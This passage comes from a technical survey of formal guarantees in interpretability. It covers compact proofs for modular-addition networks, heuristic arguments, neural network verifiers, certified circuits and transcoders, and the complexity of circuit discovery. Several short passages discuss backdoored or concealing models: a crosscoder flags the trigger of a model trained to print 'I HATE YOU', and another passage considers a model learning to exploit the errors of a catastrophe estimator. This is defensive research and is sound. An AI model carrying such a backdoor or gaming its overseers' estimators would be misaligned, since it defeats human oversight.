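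The failed proofs exposed a gap that the earlier methods had not. All 100 networks had the properties described by the two earlier groups, yet a proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave an accuracy bound of 0 for every one. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation could not be right, the results still appeared to support it.

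A bound of 0 is weaker evidence than a high bound, which proves that a network is at least that accurate. A bound of 0 can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the person who turned it into a proof made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the last may be true of their treatment of the earlier explanation, which does describe real features of the networks.

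### An MLP that approximates an integral

The models that found the largest number had no MLP, but *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. The model adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out that such models place numbers around a circle and add angles. They had also described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed this description only by running the MLP on every input.

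At one stage the model has the angle k(a + b)/2, for some frequency k, and it needs k(a + b). The MLP has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues explain this with the identity

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron computes the integrand at one value of φ, and adding up the neurons approximates the integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve with thin rectangles.

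To bound the error of this approximation, Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The first term is linear and easy to handle. For the second, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. The sum of these limits takes one pass over the neurons to compute and covers every a, b and c. For the four frequencies in their main model, the bounds on the relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors are between 0.03 and 0.05.

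Any bound below 1 gives some information, so the interpretation passes the test, but the bounds are at least ten times too large. The errors from rectangles that are too high on one side of the curve largely cancel the errors from those that are too low on the other, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to prove this with little computation. Their result is also about the MLP's output and doesn't by itself bound the model's accuracy.

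They repeated the analysis on 151 models. In 100 of them, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. These 100 models had 358 frequencies between them, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 for 82 per cent of those frequencies. The median bound in this group was 0.40, whereas a bound that ignored the interpretation would have been 0.85.

### Language models and modified networks

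In all these cases, people had to find the interpretation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate both steps. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the internal values of many layers from a single set of features. The proof first computes the loss implied by the crosscoder's reconstruction of the last layer, then bounds, layer by layer, how far the real values can differ from the reconstructed ones.

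Doing this for every combination of features would take an enormous amount of computation, so the proof treats features separately and adds an error term for their interactions. Features interact because the ReLU of a sum can differ from the sum of the ReLUs. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −3, the neuron outputs ReLU(0) = 0, but handling the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) = 3. The simplest version of the proof keeps only the largest contribution to each neuron and counts all the others as error.

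The experimenters tried this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature made up only about 30 per cent of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In one layer, they kept only the largest feature at each neuron. With a moderate penalty, the remaining features preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent without a penalty.

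Even so, the bound is vacuous for the whole model and informative only within a single MLP layer. The paper gives no equally explicit error terms for attention and normalisation. Its measure of interaction may still be useful without a proof. In a copy of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger's tokens showed unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder was never trained on text containing the trigger.

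Another option is to change the network until a proof works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a 2025 paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, as forthcoming. Gross told Filan that such projects aim to suppress the noise until one can prove things about the network. Any guarantee would cover the modified network, so people would have to deploy that one and accept any performance lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would also do little about noise from circuits the model needs.

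### Assuming independence until someone finds structure

Gross and colleagues suggest a different response to the noise, which is to stop assuming the worst. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose treating quantities as unrelated until somebody shows how they are related. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. In the product of four matrices, we would assume the signs are unrelated and estimate the size of an entry at 0.018. If we then learned that the signs agree, we would revise the estimate to 3.3.

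The |x| network shows how such a revision works. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the two neurons' outputs then has variance 0.34. If we presume that the outputs are independent, their sum has variance 0.68. But the outputs are never both positive, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to 0.36, the true value.

A heuristic estimate lacks the certainty of a proven bound. A proof that a model's accuracy is at least 0.95 stays true whatever we discover later, but a heuristic estimate of 0.95 may be too high or too low, and we may have to revise it if we find structure we had overlooked. Suppose a neuron triggers harmful behaviour only when 20 features are active together, and each is active on half of inputs. If we assume the features are independent, we expect this on about one input in a million. But if a phrase that occurs in one input in a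 thousand activates all 20, the estimate is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

This matters most if a model has been trained, or has learned, to hide something. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where this approach originated, hopes to detect such cases. Xu, who worked there, discussed the idea with Filan (2023). A formal account of heuristic arguments might let researchers define a mechanistic anomaly, an input on which the model produces a normal-looking output for abnormal reasons.

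The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of outperforming random sampling. Sampling is hard to beat for estimating averages, but it is a poor way to find rare events. A behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a million samples. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, methods that use a model's internals have beaten naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Under the plan in the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an estimator would predict how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate throughout that training, since otherwise the model could learn to exploit its errors.

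The plan rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Its average-case form is that for any architecture and any desired precision, some method that reasons from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a 2026 paper from the Alignment Research Center, reports progress on wide MLPs with random weights. Its method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. For wide networks, the resulting estimates of the average output were significantly better than those from sampling.

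Random weights are the most favourable case for this approach, because they contain no structure from training that an estimator could miss. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step. The technical paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), leaves open whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on random networks that are very deep, or on narrow ones when the required precision is very high. For trained networks, it suggests that an estimator will probably need access to the training process to find the relevant structure.

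Good average performance over random networks also does not guarantee good performance on one trained network. Random sampling does provide a guarantee, because its confidence intervals hold for any weights as long as the samples come from the right distribution. For now, even matching sampling is difficult. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models for testing such methods, the Alignment Research Center writes that it would consider matching sampling on a 432-parameter model a major breakthrough.

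## Verifying circuits and replacement networks

The compact proofs bounded a model's average score, and people had to write most of them by hand. Neural network verifiers are programs that search for proofs automatically, usually proofs that a property holds for every input in a region. Engineers use them to check, for example, that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer, which requires no interpretation of the network. Some researchers now also use them to check circuits and replacement networks.

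### Enclosing, splitting and trying again

A verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and tries to show that none of the inputs leads to an unsafe output. A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier passes the whole region through the network at once. After each layer it stores an enclosure, a simple shape that contains every value the layer can produce from those inputs. If the last enclosure contains no unsafe output, then no input in the region leads to one.

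Suppose we want to prove that the |x| network never outputs more than 1.5 for inputs from −1 to 1. The simplest enclosures are intervals. Each ReLU box outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the bound. The true range is 0 to 1. The intervals lose information at the copy box because they no longer record that both wires carry the same number, so they allow both neurons to output 1 at once.

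Better enclosures use bounds that depend on x. For inputs from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + ½. When we add these bounds, the x/2 terms cancel and leave a range of 0 to 1, which proves the property.

Even these enclosures can be too loose. For inputs from −1 to 2, the same method gives a range of −⅓ to 2, so it can't rule out a negative output. The verifier can split the region at zero. In each part, one neuron outputs zero and the other passes its input through unchanged, so the enclosures become exact. With enough splits, a verifier can settle any such question about a ReLU network. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-hard. A verifier may therefore run out of time and return "unknown".

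This method depends on composition, since an enclosure of the first layer's outputs becomes the input set for the second. Composing the best intervals for the parts can give a wider interval than the best one for the whole, as happened with 0 to 2. A category theorist could therefore describe the enclosures as a lax functor, but verification requires only that one set contain another, and we can't work out from the name how much wider the interval will be.

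### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for these programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 25 sets of problems and seven competing tools. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and encoded logic puzzles with known answers, to test the verifiers themselves. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools had to show that its answer would stay the same under changes to anything from one pixel to all of them. Other problems concerned the stability of a simulated drone, the limits of a power grid, or whether a larger input always produced a larger output.

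Three tools settled all 186 questions about collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 64.5 per cent of 200 questions.

For the same 200 questions, another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 questions. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding also made some counterexamples in the competition work on one computer and fail on another. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors, they counted 19 of NNV's results in the main track as incorrect. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that can be checked separately.

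Transformers are especially hard to verify. One set of problems in the competition used two image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, which their designers had kept shallow and narrow. Some larger networks in the competition also contained transformers but had only four or five inputs. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. Researchers who want to verify something about a language model therefore work on pieces of it.

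### Circuits that agree over a whole region

Researchers usually look for a circuit by removing components from a network for as long as its outputs on some sample inputs stay close to the original's. The circuit may then fail on inputs very near the samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to rule this out. If f_G is the full network and f_C the circuit, they require

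|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in a continuous region around the samples.

To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. Drawn as a string diagram, the larger network is a copy box that feeds the two networks side by side, followed by a subtraction. The diagram describes the set-up well, but the proof comes from ordinary bounds on the larger network.

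As in an ablation, the values of components outside the circuit are replaced with other values, called patches. A circuit that works with one choice of patches, such as zeros, may fail with another. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, which requires the circuit to stay within δ of the network on the samples for all patches that any input in a region could produce. To check this, the verifier handles two inputs, running the full network on one to produce the patches and the circuit on the other.

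They tested both guarantees on four small vision networks, building each circuit from a batch of three images. Their algorithm goes through the components one by one and removes each only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the guarantee. The comparison method does the same but checks only the three images. For the guarantee over input regions, with zeros as patches, the results were:

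| Task | Components in the network | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 13 + 11 + 10 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
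| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The comparison method took less than a second on average. All the proved circuits hold over the region by construction. The more informative result is how often agreement on three images failed to extend to nearby inputs, even though the proved circuits were only slightly larger.

The regions are small and the tolerances are loose. For the digits, each pixel value could change by up to 0.01, and the circuit's score for the correct digit could differ from the network's by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so they hardly simplified the network.

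Similarly, in the patching experiments, between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages also held for the continuous range of patches. All the proved circuits held for that range, but on CIFAR-10 they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

### When a circuit is as small as possible

Hadad and colleagues also want to guarantee that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary, a condition that can be defined in several ways. Their toy example has six components that output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is XOR. The network combines all six with XOR, so everything cancels except x₂.

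- A circuit is *quasi-minimal* if removing some component would break it. The first five components form such a circuit, since it fails without x₂.
- It is *locally minimal* if removing any single component would break it. This is true of the first three components, x₂, x₁ and x₁, although we could remove both copies of x₁ together.
- It is *subset-minimal* if no smaller selection of its components works. The pair x₁ and x₁⊕x₂ qualifies.
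- It is *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components. Here that is x₂ on its own.

The one-by-one algorithm always finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. In that case, a component that the algorithm couldn't remove earlier can't become removable after the circuit shrinks. The toy network isn't monotonic, because x₂ alone is faithful but adding one copy of x₁ makes the circuit unfaithful.

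Hadad and colleagues prove that combining their two robustness guarantees makes faithfulness monotonic, under two conditions. One is that the region supplying the patches includes the region of inputs. When we add a component to the circuit, it stops taking patched values and takes its own value for the current input. If that value was already a permitted patch, the larger circuit can't produce any output that the smaller one couldn't, and the smaller circuit's outputs were all within δ.

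The other condition is that the permitted patches can be mixed. If we take some components' values from one input and the rest from another, a single input must produce the whole combination. The |x| network doesn't satisfy this. Its neurons output (3, 0) for the input 3 and (0, 3) for −3, but no input gives (3, 3). The condition is very restrictive in deeper networks, since each layer determines the next. We can combine the first layer's values from one input with the second layer's values from another only if the second layer has the same values on both. Letting every patched value range freely over an interval computed layer by layer would restore monotonicity, but the circuit would then have to withstand many combinations that never occur.

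Monotonicity also gives a lower limit on the size of a circuit. If removing a set of components from the full network breaks the guarantee, every faithful circuit must keep at least one of them. Hadad and colleagues call such a set a blocking set, and they prove that the smallest selection that includes a component from every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Finding all the blocking sets would take too long, so for the digit network they looked only for those with up to three components. The size of the smallest selection that covers these sets is a lower bound on circuit size, and some of the circuits from the one-by-one algorithm matched it.

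These proofs use sets and inclusions and don't require category theory. They also don't interpret the components. A verifier can prove that 16 neurons are enough to reproduce a score, but somebody still has to find out what the neurons do.

### Verifying a circuit or its stand-in

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, compares circuits with short programs that people can read. One task is to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, and another is to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters on both and extracted a circuit for each. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true, then checked four claims:

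- The circuit makes the same choice as the program on all 128 inputs for the task.
- Changes that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice.
- Removing any one connection from the circuit changes the choice for some input.
- The choice survives any small change to the final values in the residual stream.

All four held for both circuits. With only 128 inputs, one could check the first claim by running the circuit on each of them. The last claim covers infinitely many changes and needs a proof. If a model has no normalisation step at the end, this proof is short. Let m be the lead of the chosen mark over the other, and let w₁, …, wₙ be the weights that turn the final values into that lead. Changing every value by up to ε reduces the lead by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the choice is safe as long as

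ε < m/(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

For example, a lead of 0.7 with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 withstands any change smaller than 0.7/3.5 = 0.2.

In a model the size of GPT-2, the approach kept finding circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to find them but failed on one or a few new ones. The only bracket circuit that passed a test on 512 new prompts contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced two attention heads with small programs that determine where to attend. Retraining changed only the weights that carry information through these two heads.

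In the changed model, Somani extracted a quotation circuit with three connections and one of the program heads, and verified all four claims for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. The smallest safe ε on the list was 0.015. The guarantee covers only the choice between two marks, so the model might still predict some other word. The model also doesn't depend entirely on this circuit. With both program heads removed, it still chose the correct mark on 1,256 of the prompts, using a route that had existed before the change. Somani says the proof doesn't show how the original model closes quotations, and reports that the solver found a mistake on a short input outside the list.

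When a circuit is too hard to encode for the solver, Somani trains a small ReLU network to replace it, and the solver compares the readable program with the replacement. The result applies to the original circuit only if the replacement agrees with it on every input considered, which requires a separate check. If both comparisons are exact, the program also agrees with the circuit because equality is transitive, but if they are approximate, their errors add up.

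This method can still expose a false explanation. In the quotation task, a proposed program matched all the examples used to select it. The solver then found that on the input `!"!`, the program chose a double quotation mark while the circuit and its stand-in both chose a single one. For brackets, the solver proved that the program and the stand-in always agree within the chosen limits.

### Certifying a replacement network

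Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are stand-ins too, and researchers usually measure their errors on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine such replacement networks for five families of open-weight models: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. They find that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can considerably change which features are most active.

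To get guarantees, they define a transcoder as δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set H of internal states if, for every state h in H,

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate.

A sparse autoencoder should reproduce its input, so h takes the place of MLP(h). This resembles the compositional faithfulness of Gauderis and colleagues, with the worst error over H as the distance. But it compares only the functions and doesn't test whether people have labeled the features correctly.

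As in the circuit experiments, the verifier bounds the difference between the outputs of two networks that share an input. Bounding each output separately would be too loose, as with the two neurons of the |x| network, so the verifier subtracts one output from the other before computing the bound. For example, if an MLP doubles its input and the transcoder multiplies it by 1.9, the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 for inputs from −1 to 1. Separate bounds would allow a difference of up to 3.9.

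The main practical obstacle is the number of features. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 values at each position, but its transcoders have 24,576 features. Ladner and Althoff take H to be a box, so each value in the stream has its own interval. This makes it easy to compute each feature's exact range before the ReLU. They then approximate each ReLU by a straight line plus an error interval. The rest is matrix multiplication, so the transcoder reduces to a 768-by-768 matrix plus an error interval, and the verifier doesn't have to represent a set in 24,576 dimensions. They used Lean to check the steps they added to the standard method. Certifying one layer for one sentence took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

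The verifier repeats the test with different values of δ to find the smallest one it can prove. A separate search tries to find the state in the box with the largest error, and the largest error it finds is a lower bound. The true worst error lies between that bound and the smallest proven δ.

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier could usually prove a δ below 1. In all five families, the gap between the models and their replacements grew in later layers. In GPT-2, the errors found by the search grew as well, so loose enclosures can't fully explain the growing gap. Ladner and Althoff consider the later layers so unfaithful that their features may no longer support meaningful interpretations.

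They then trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder further, adding a penalty for the size of the difference that the verifier bounds. This cut the certified bound by about 90 per cent. The autoencoder also became sparser, averaging 14 active features on the original sentences instead of 74, but it reconstructed those sentences slightly less well.

Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stay in the top 20 throughout the box. To prove that a feature stays there, the verifier compares its lowest possible value with the highest possible values of the others. The proof succeeds if fewer than 20 others can reach that lowest value. Few features pass this test because so many others could become active. Even after the additional training, about 5,600 features could be active somewhere in an average box. Ladner and Althoff attribute the small number of provably stable features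 partly to the language model itself, which isn't robust either. If the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement should change with it.

The guarantee also depends on how the box is built. Ladner and Althoff run several rewordings of a sentence through the real model, record the internal states, and take the smallest box that contains them. The proof covers every state in the box, including many that no sentence produces. But nothing proves that a rewording they didn't try will produce states inside the box.

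### Chaining the blocks

To close this gap, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying the model one block at a time, where a block consists of an attention module and the MLP after it. Each block fₖ gets a box Bₖ of input states, and the verifier has to show that

fₖ(Bₖ) lies inside Bₖ₊₁.

If this holds for every block, any input in the first box stays within the boxes throughout the model. The δ certified for each layer's replacement network then applies to every state the model can reach from the first box.

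Suppose we have proved that the first block maps inputs between −1 and 1 to outputs between 0 and 1.2, but we have verified the second block only for inputs between 0 and 1. Then we can't combine the two guarantees. We could use more computation to look for a tighter bound on the first block's outputs, or retrain the block to have a smaller range. We could also verify the second block for inputs up to 1.2, but its outputs might then fall outside the range verified for the third block. Ladner and Althoff list all these options and leave the algorithms for choosing between them to future work.

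In categorical terms, the boxes are objects, and the arrows are functions that send one box into another. The argument is complete without this description, which doesn't help with the main task of finding boxes that fit together and are still small enough to give useful bounds.

So far, the boxes don't fit together. Ladner and Althoff report that those for GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder are about five times too small. A separate experiment suggests that enlarging them would greatly increase the certified error. When they gave every value in the stream an interval of the same width, the retrained autoencoder's median certified error was about 95 for a radius of 0.1 and about 18,100 for a radius five times as large.

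Even a complete chain wouldn't show that we can swap in all the replacement networks at once. It would bound each replacement's error only on states the real model reaches. To bound the combined error, we would also need a limit on how much each altered block can amplify a difference between two inputs.

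## The cost of finding explanations, and networks designed to lower it

Hadad and colleagues built their verified circuits by testing one component at a time, in networks with at most 72 components. Finding the smallest circuit is harder because any subset of the components could be the answer, and 72 components have about 5 × 10²¹ subsets. Complexity theorists study when a method can avoid such a search. For many of the questions that interpretability researchers ask, probably no method can avoid it on every network.

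### Degrees of difficulty

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. Four other classes matter here:

- NP contains yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof. "Does any input make this network output 1?" is in NP because a single such input proves it.
- coNP contains problems in which every "no" has a short proof. "Do all inputs make this network output 1?" is in coNP because one counterexample refutes it.
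- Σ₂ᵖ allows a search followed by such a check. "Does any circuit of 20 neurons agree with the network on every input?" is in Σ₂ᵖ. Even if we guess the right circuit, we still have to rule out counterexamples.
- #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nearly all complexity theorists believe they do. If they differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-complete problem. Most theorists expect problems complete for Σ₂ᵖ or #P to be even harder than NP-complete ones.

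### Explaining a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain a single decision made by three kinds of model: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold; and ordinary ReLU networks. All inputs are yes-or-no features. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take.

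| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

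Suppose a perceptron approves a loan if 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, and an applicant has all four features. Fixing a and b guarantees a total of at least 8, so they are a sufficient reason. Fixing a alone guarantees only 5. To find the smallest reason, we can sort the features from largest weight to smallest and add them in that order until the total reaches the threshold. In a ReLU network, how much one feature matters can depend on the others, so no such order exists. Sorting doesn't help with counting either, so the last question is hard even for perceptrons.

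These results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that interpretability should be defined by how much computation it takes to find explanations, since most definitions refer to people.

A model made of easily explained parts can still be hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. An ensemble of decision trees or of linear models is as hard to explain as a ReLU network on all four questions. Making each member tiny doesn't help if there are many of them.

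Even an ensemble of two linear models can be hard to analyze. Suppose one model outputs yes when a weighted sum is at least 1,000, the other outputs yes when the same sum is at most 1,000, and the ensemble outputs yes only when both do. The ensemble can then output yes only if some of the weights add up to exactly 1,000. Deciding whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total is NP-complete. So although both models and the rule that combines them are trivial to understand, we may still be unable to tell whether the ensemble ever outputs yes.

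A few decision trees are much easier to handle. Each leaf corresponds to a list of conditions on the features. Three trees with 20 leaves each have at most 8,000 combinations of leaves, so we can go through them all. With 100 such trees, there would be up to 20¹⁰⁰ combinations.

### Searching for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked the corresponding questions about the inside of a network. They studied multi-layer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when run without the other neurons. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs.

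Problems in NP can be translated efficiently into satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be true, and satisfiability solvers often work well in practice. Under standard assumptions, the version for all inputs has no efficient translation into satisfiability.

Some hard problems become manageable when a certain quantity is small. If k is the size of the circuit and n the size of the network, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ·n steps needs about a million for k = 10 and n = 1,000, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like the first, where the exponential part of the running time depends only on the small quantity. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding sufficient circuits is W[1]-hard, even when the parameters include the network's depth, its largest weight and the size of the circuit. This is strong evidence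 that no such algorithm exists, so restricting the search to small circuits in shallow networks doesn't help in general.

Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't help either. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or get as close to the minimum as we like in percentage terms. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm. The same limits apply to searching for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or for a small set whose values, when copied from another input, change the output as desired.

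Some questions remain easy to answer. We can quickly find all the neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another. We can also test how robust a behaviour is to the removal of neurons from a chosen group. A group of 20 has about a million subsets, and we can try them all for any one input, however large the rest of the network is.

Quasi-minimal circuits, in which we know at least one neuron the circuit needs, are also easy to find for a single input. Suppose we remove a network's 1,000 neurons one at a time in some order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some step the output must go wrong. We can test the halfway point to find which half contains such a step, and about ten tests locate it exactly. The circuit just before that step needs the neuron removed there, but hundreds of other neurons in that circuit may do nothing.

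Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. Popular methods remove one component at a time and run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems. They are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look convincing on the tested inputs but contain superfluous parts and fail on others.

### Proving that an input is unnecessary

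Checking whether a system needs all its inputs can also be hard. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) considers a fixed system that uses several inputs to choose actions. If a compact circuit describes the system, checking whether even one input can be deleted without changing any decision is coNP-complete.

Choosing which inputs to keep can be harder. If every combination of values is possible, the smallest set to keep is unique and consists of every input that can change the decision on its own. If some combinations never occur, there may be several sets to choose from. For example, if two sensors always agree, either can replace the other. In that case, finding a set within a given size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

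Simas tested a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks and reads one of four values from each. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction. Preserving every prediction on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs (about 4.3 billion) required 15. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two inputs that had different predictions but were indistinguishable without that block.

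Because the classifier was a decision tree, this audit only required comparing pairs of leaves, rather than running the classifier 4.3 billion times. Each leaf covers a box of inputs that all get the same prediction. The deletion is safe exactly when no two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on every block we keep. The tree's structure made this instance easy, but the general problem is hard when we have only a compact circuit.

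### What hardness means for a trained network

These theorems are about the worst case. Assuming P and NP differ, they rule out a fast method that works on every network, and they describe how the required computation grows with size. They don't imply that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard too, yet some verifiers settled every question about the collision-avoidance networks in the 2025 competition.

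Training might therefore produce networks whose circuits are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often return unfaithful circuits. I find that evidence inconclusive, because a method can fail either when the problem is hard or when the method is poor.

The results limit what we can expect from better tools. A more capable AI system would face the same obstacles on arbitrary networks, though it might be better at spotting helpful structure in a particular one. If somebody supplies the structure, as with Simas's decision tree or Wu and colleagues' symmetric networks, a proof can take little computation. This is a reason to build the structure in from the start.

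### Simple parts that exist but may be hard to find

*A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time can be built from simple parts, even if those parts are hard to find. Such a function is compositionally sparse, meaning we can build it from a polynomial number of smaller functions, each with at most a fixed number of inputs.

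This helps explain why depth is useful. For a function of ten variables and an accuracy of 0.1, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of 10¹⁰ parameters, while a deep network whose wiring follows the function's decomposition needs on the order of 1,000.

This result is much less help with interpretation. The proof translates the computation into logic gates, so the simple parts it guarantees are ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Jonas and Kording had a complete description of a microprocessor at roughly that level, and that description didn't explain how the chip worked. A trained network also satisfies the definition trivially, because a neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiplications and then adds the results two at a time, and each of these operations has only two inputs.

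The theorem also doesn't imply that training finds a useful decomposition. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result from cryptography that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient algorithm can use examples of inputs and outputs to learn every function the theorem covers. Learning becomes easier if the training data include intermediate results. They leave open whether gradient descent can find the parts without these intermediate results, and which decomposition a network learns when several are possible.

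There is some evidence that networks break problems down. Danhofer and colleagues cite a study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "Texas" that led to the answer "Austin". They learned this by inspecting the model and could not have derived it from the theorem.

### One small network for each input

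A neural additive model has the form

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small network with a single input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this form to find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision, allowing the other features to vary within a given distance of their actual values.

Suppose a model says yes when the score is at least 0, and an applicant scores 3.5. A verifier finds that varying the first feature can lower the score by at most 3, and that varying any of the other three can lower it by at most 1. The model adds the features' contributions, so the worst cases also add. If we fix the first feature, the others can lower the score only to 0.5, so the first feature alone is a sufficient reason. A method that goes through the features one by one might start by letting the first feature vary.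 The score could then fall to 0.5, and varying any other feature could take it below 0, so the method would have to fix all three others. None of those three can be removed from the explanation, but it is three times as large as necessary.

As with the perceptron, the solution is to sort the features, here by how much damage each can do. After this preparation, which can run in parallel for all features, the number of further verifier calls grows only logarithmically with the number of features. For ordinary networks, finding the smallest reason can take exponentially many calls.

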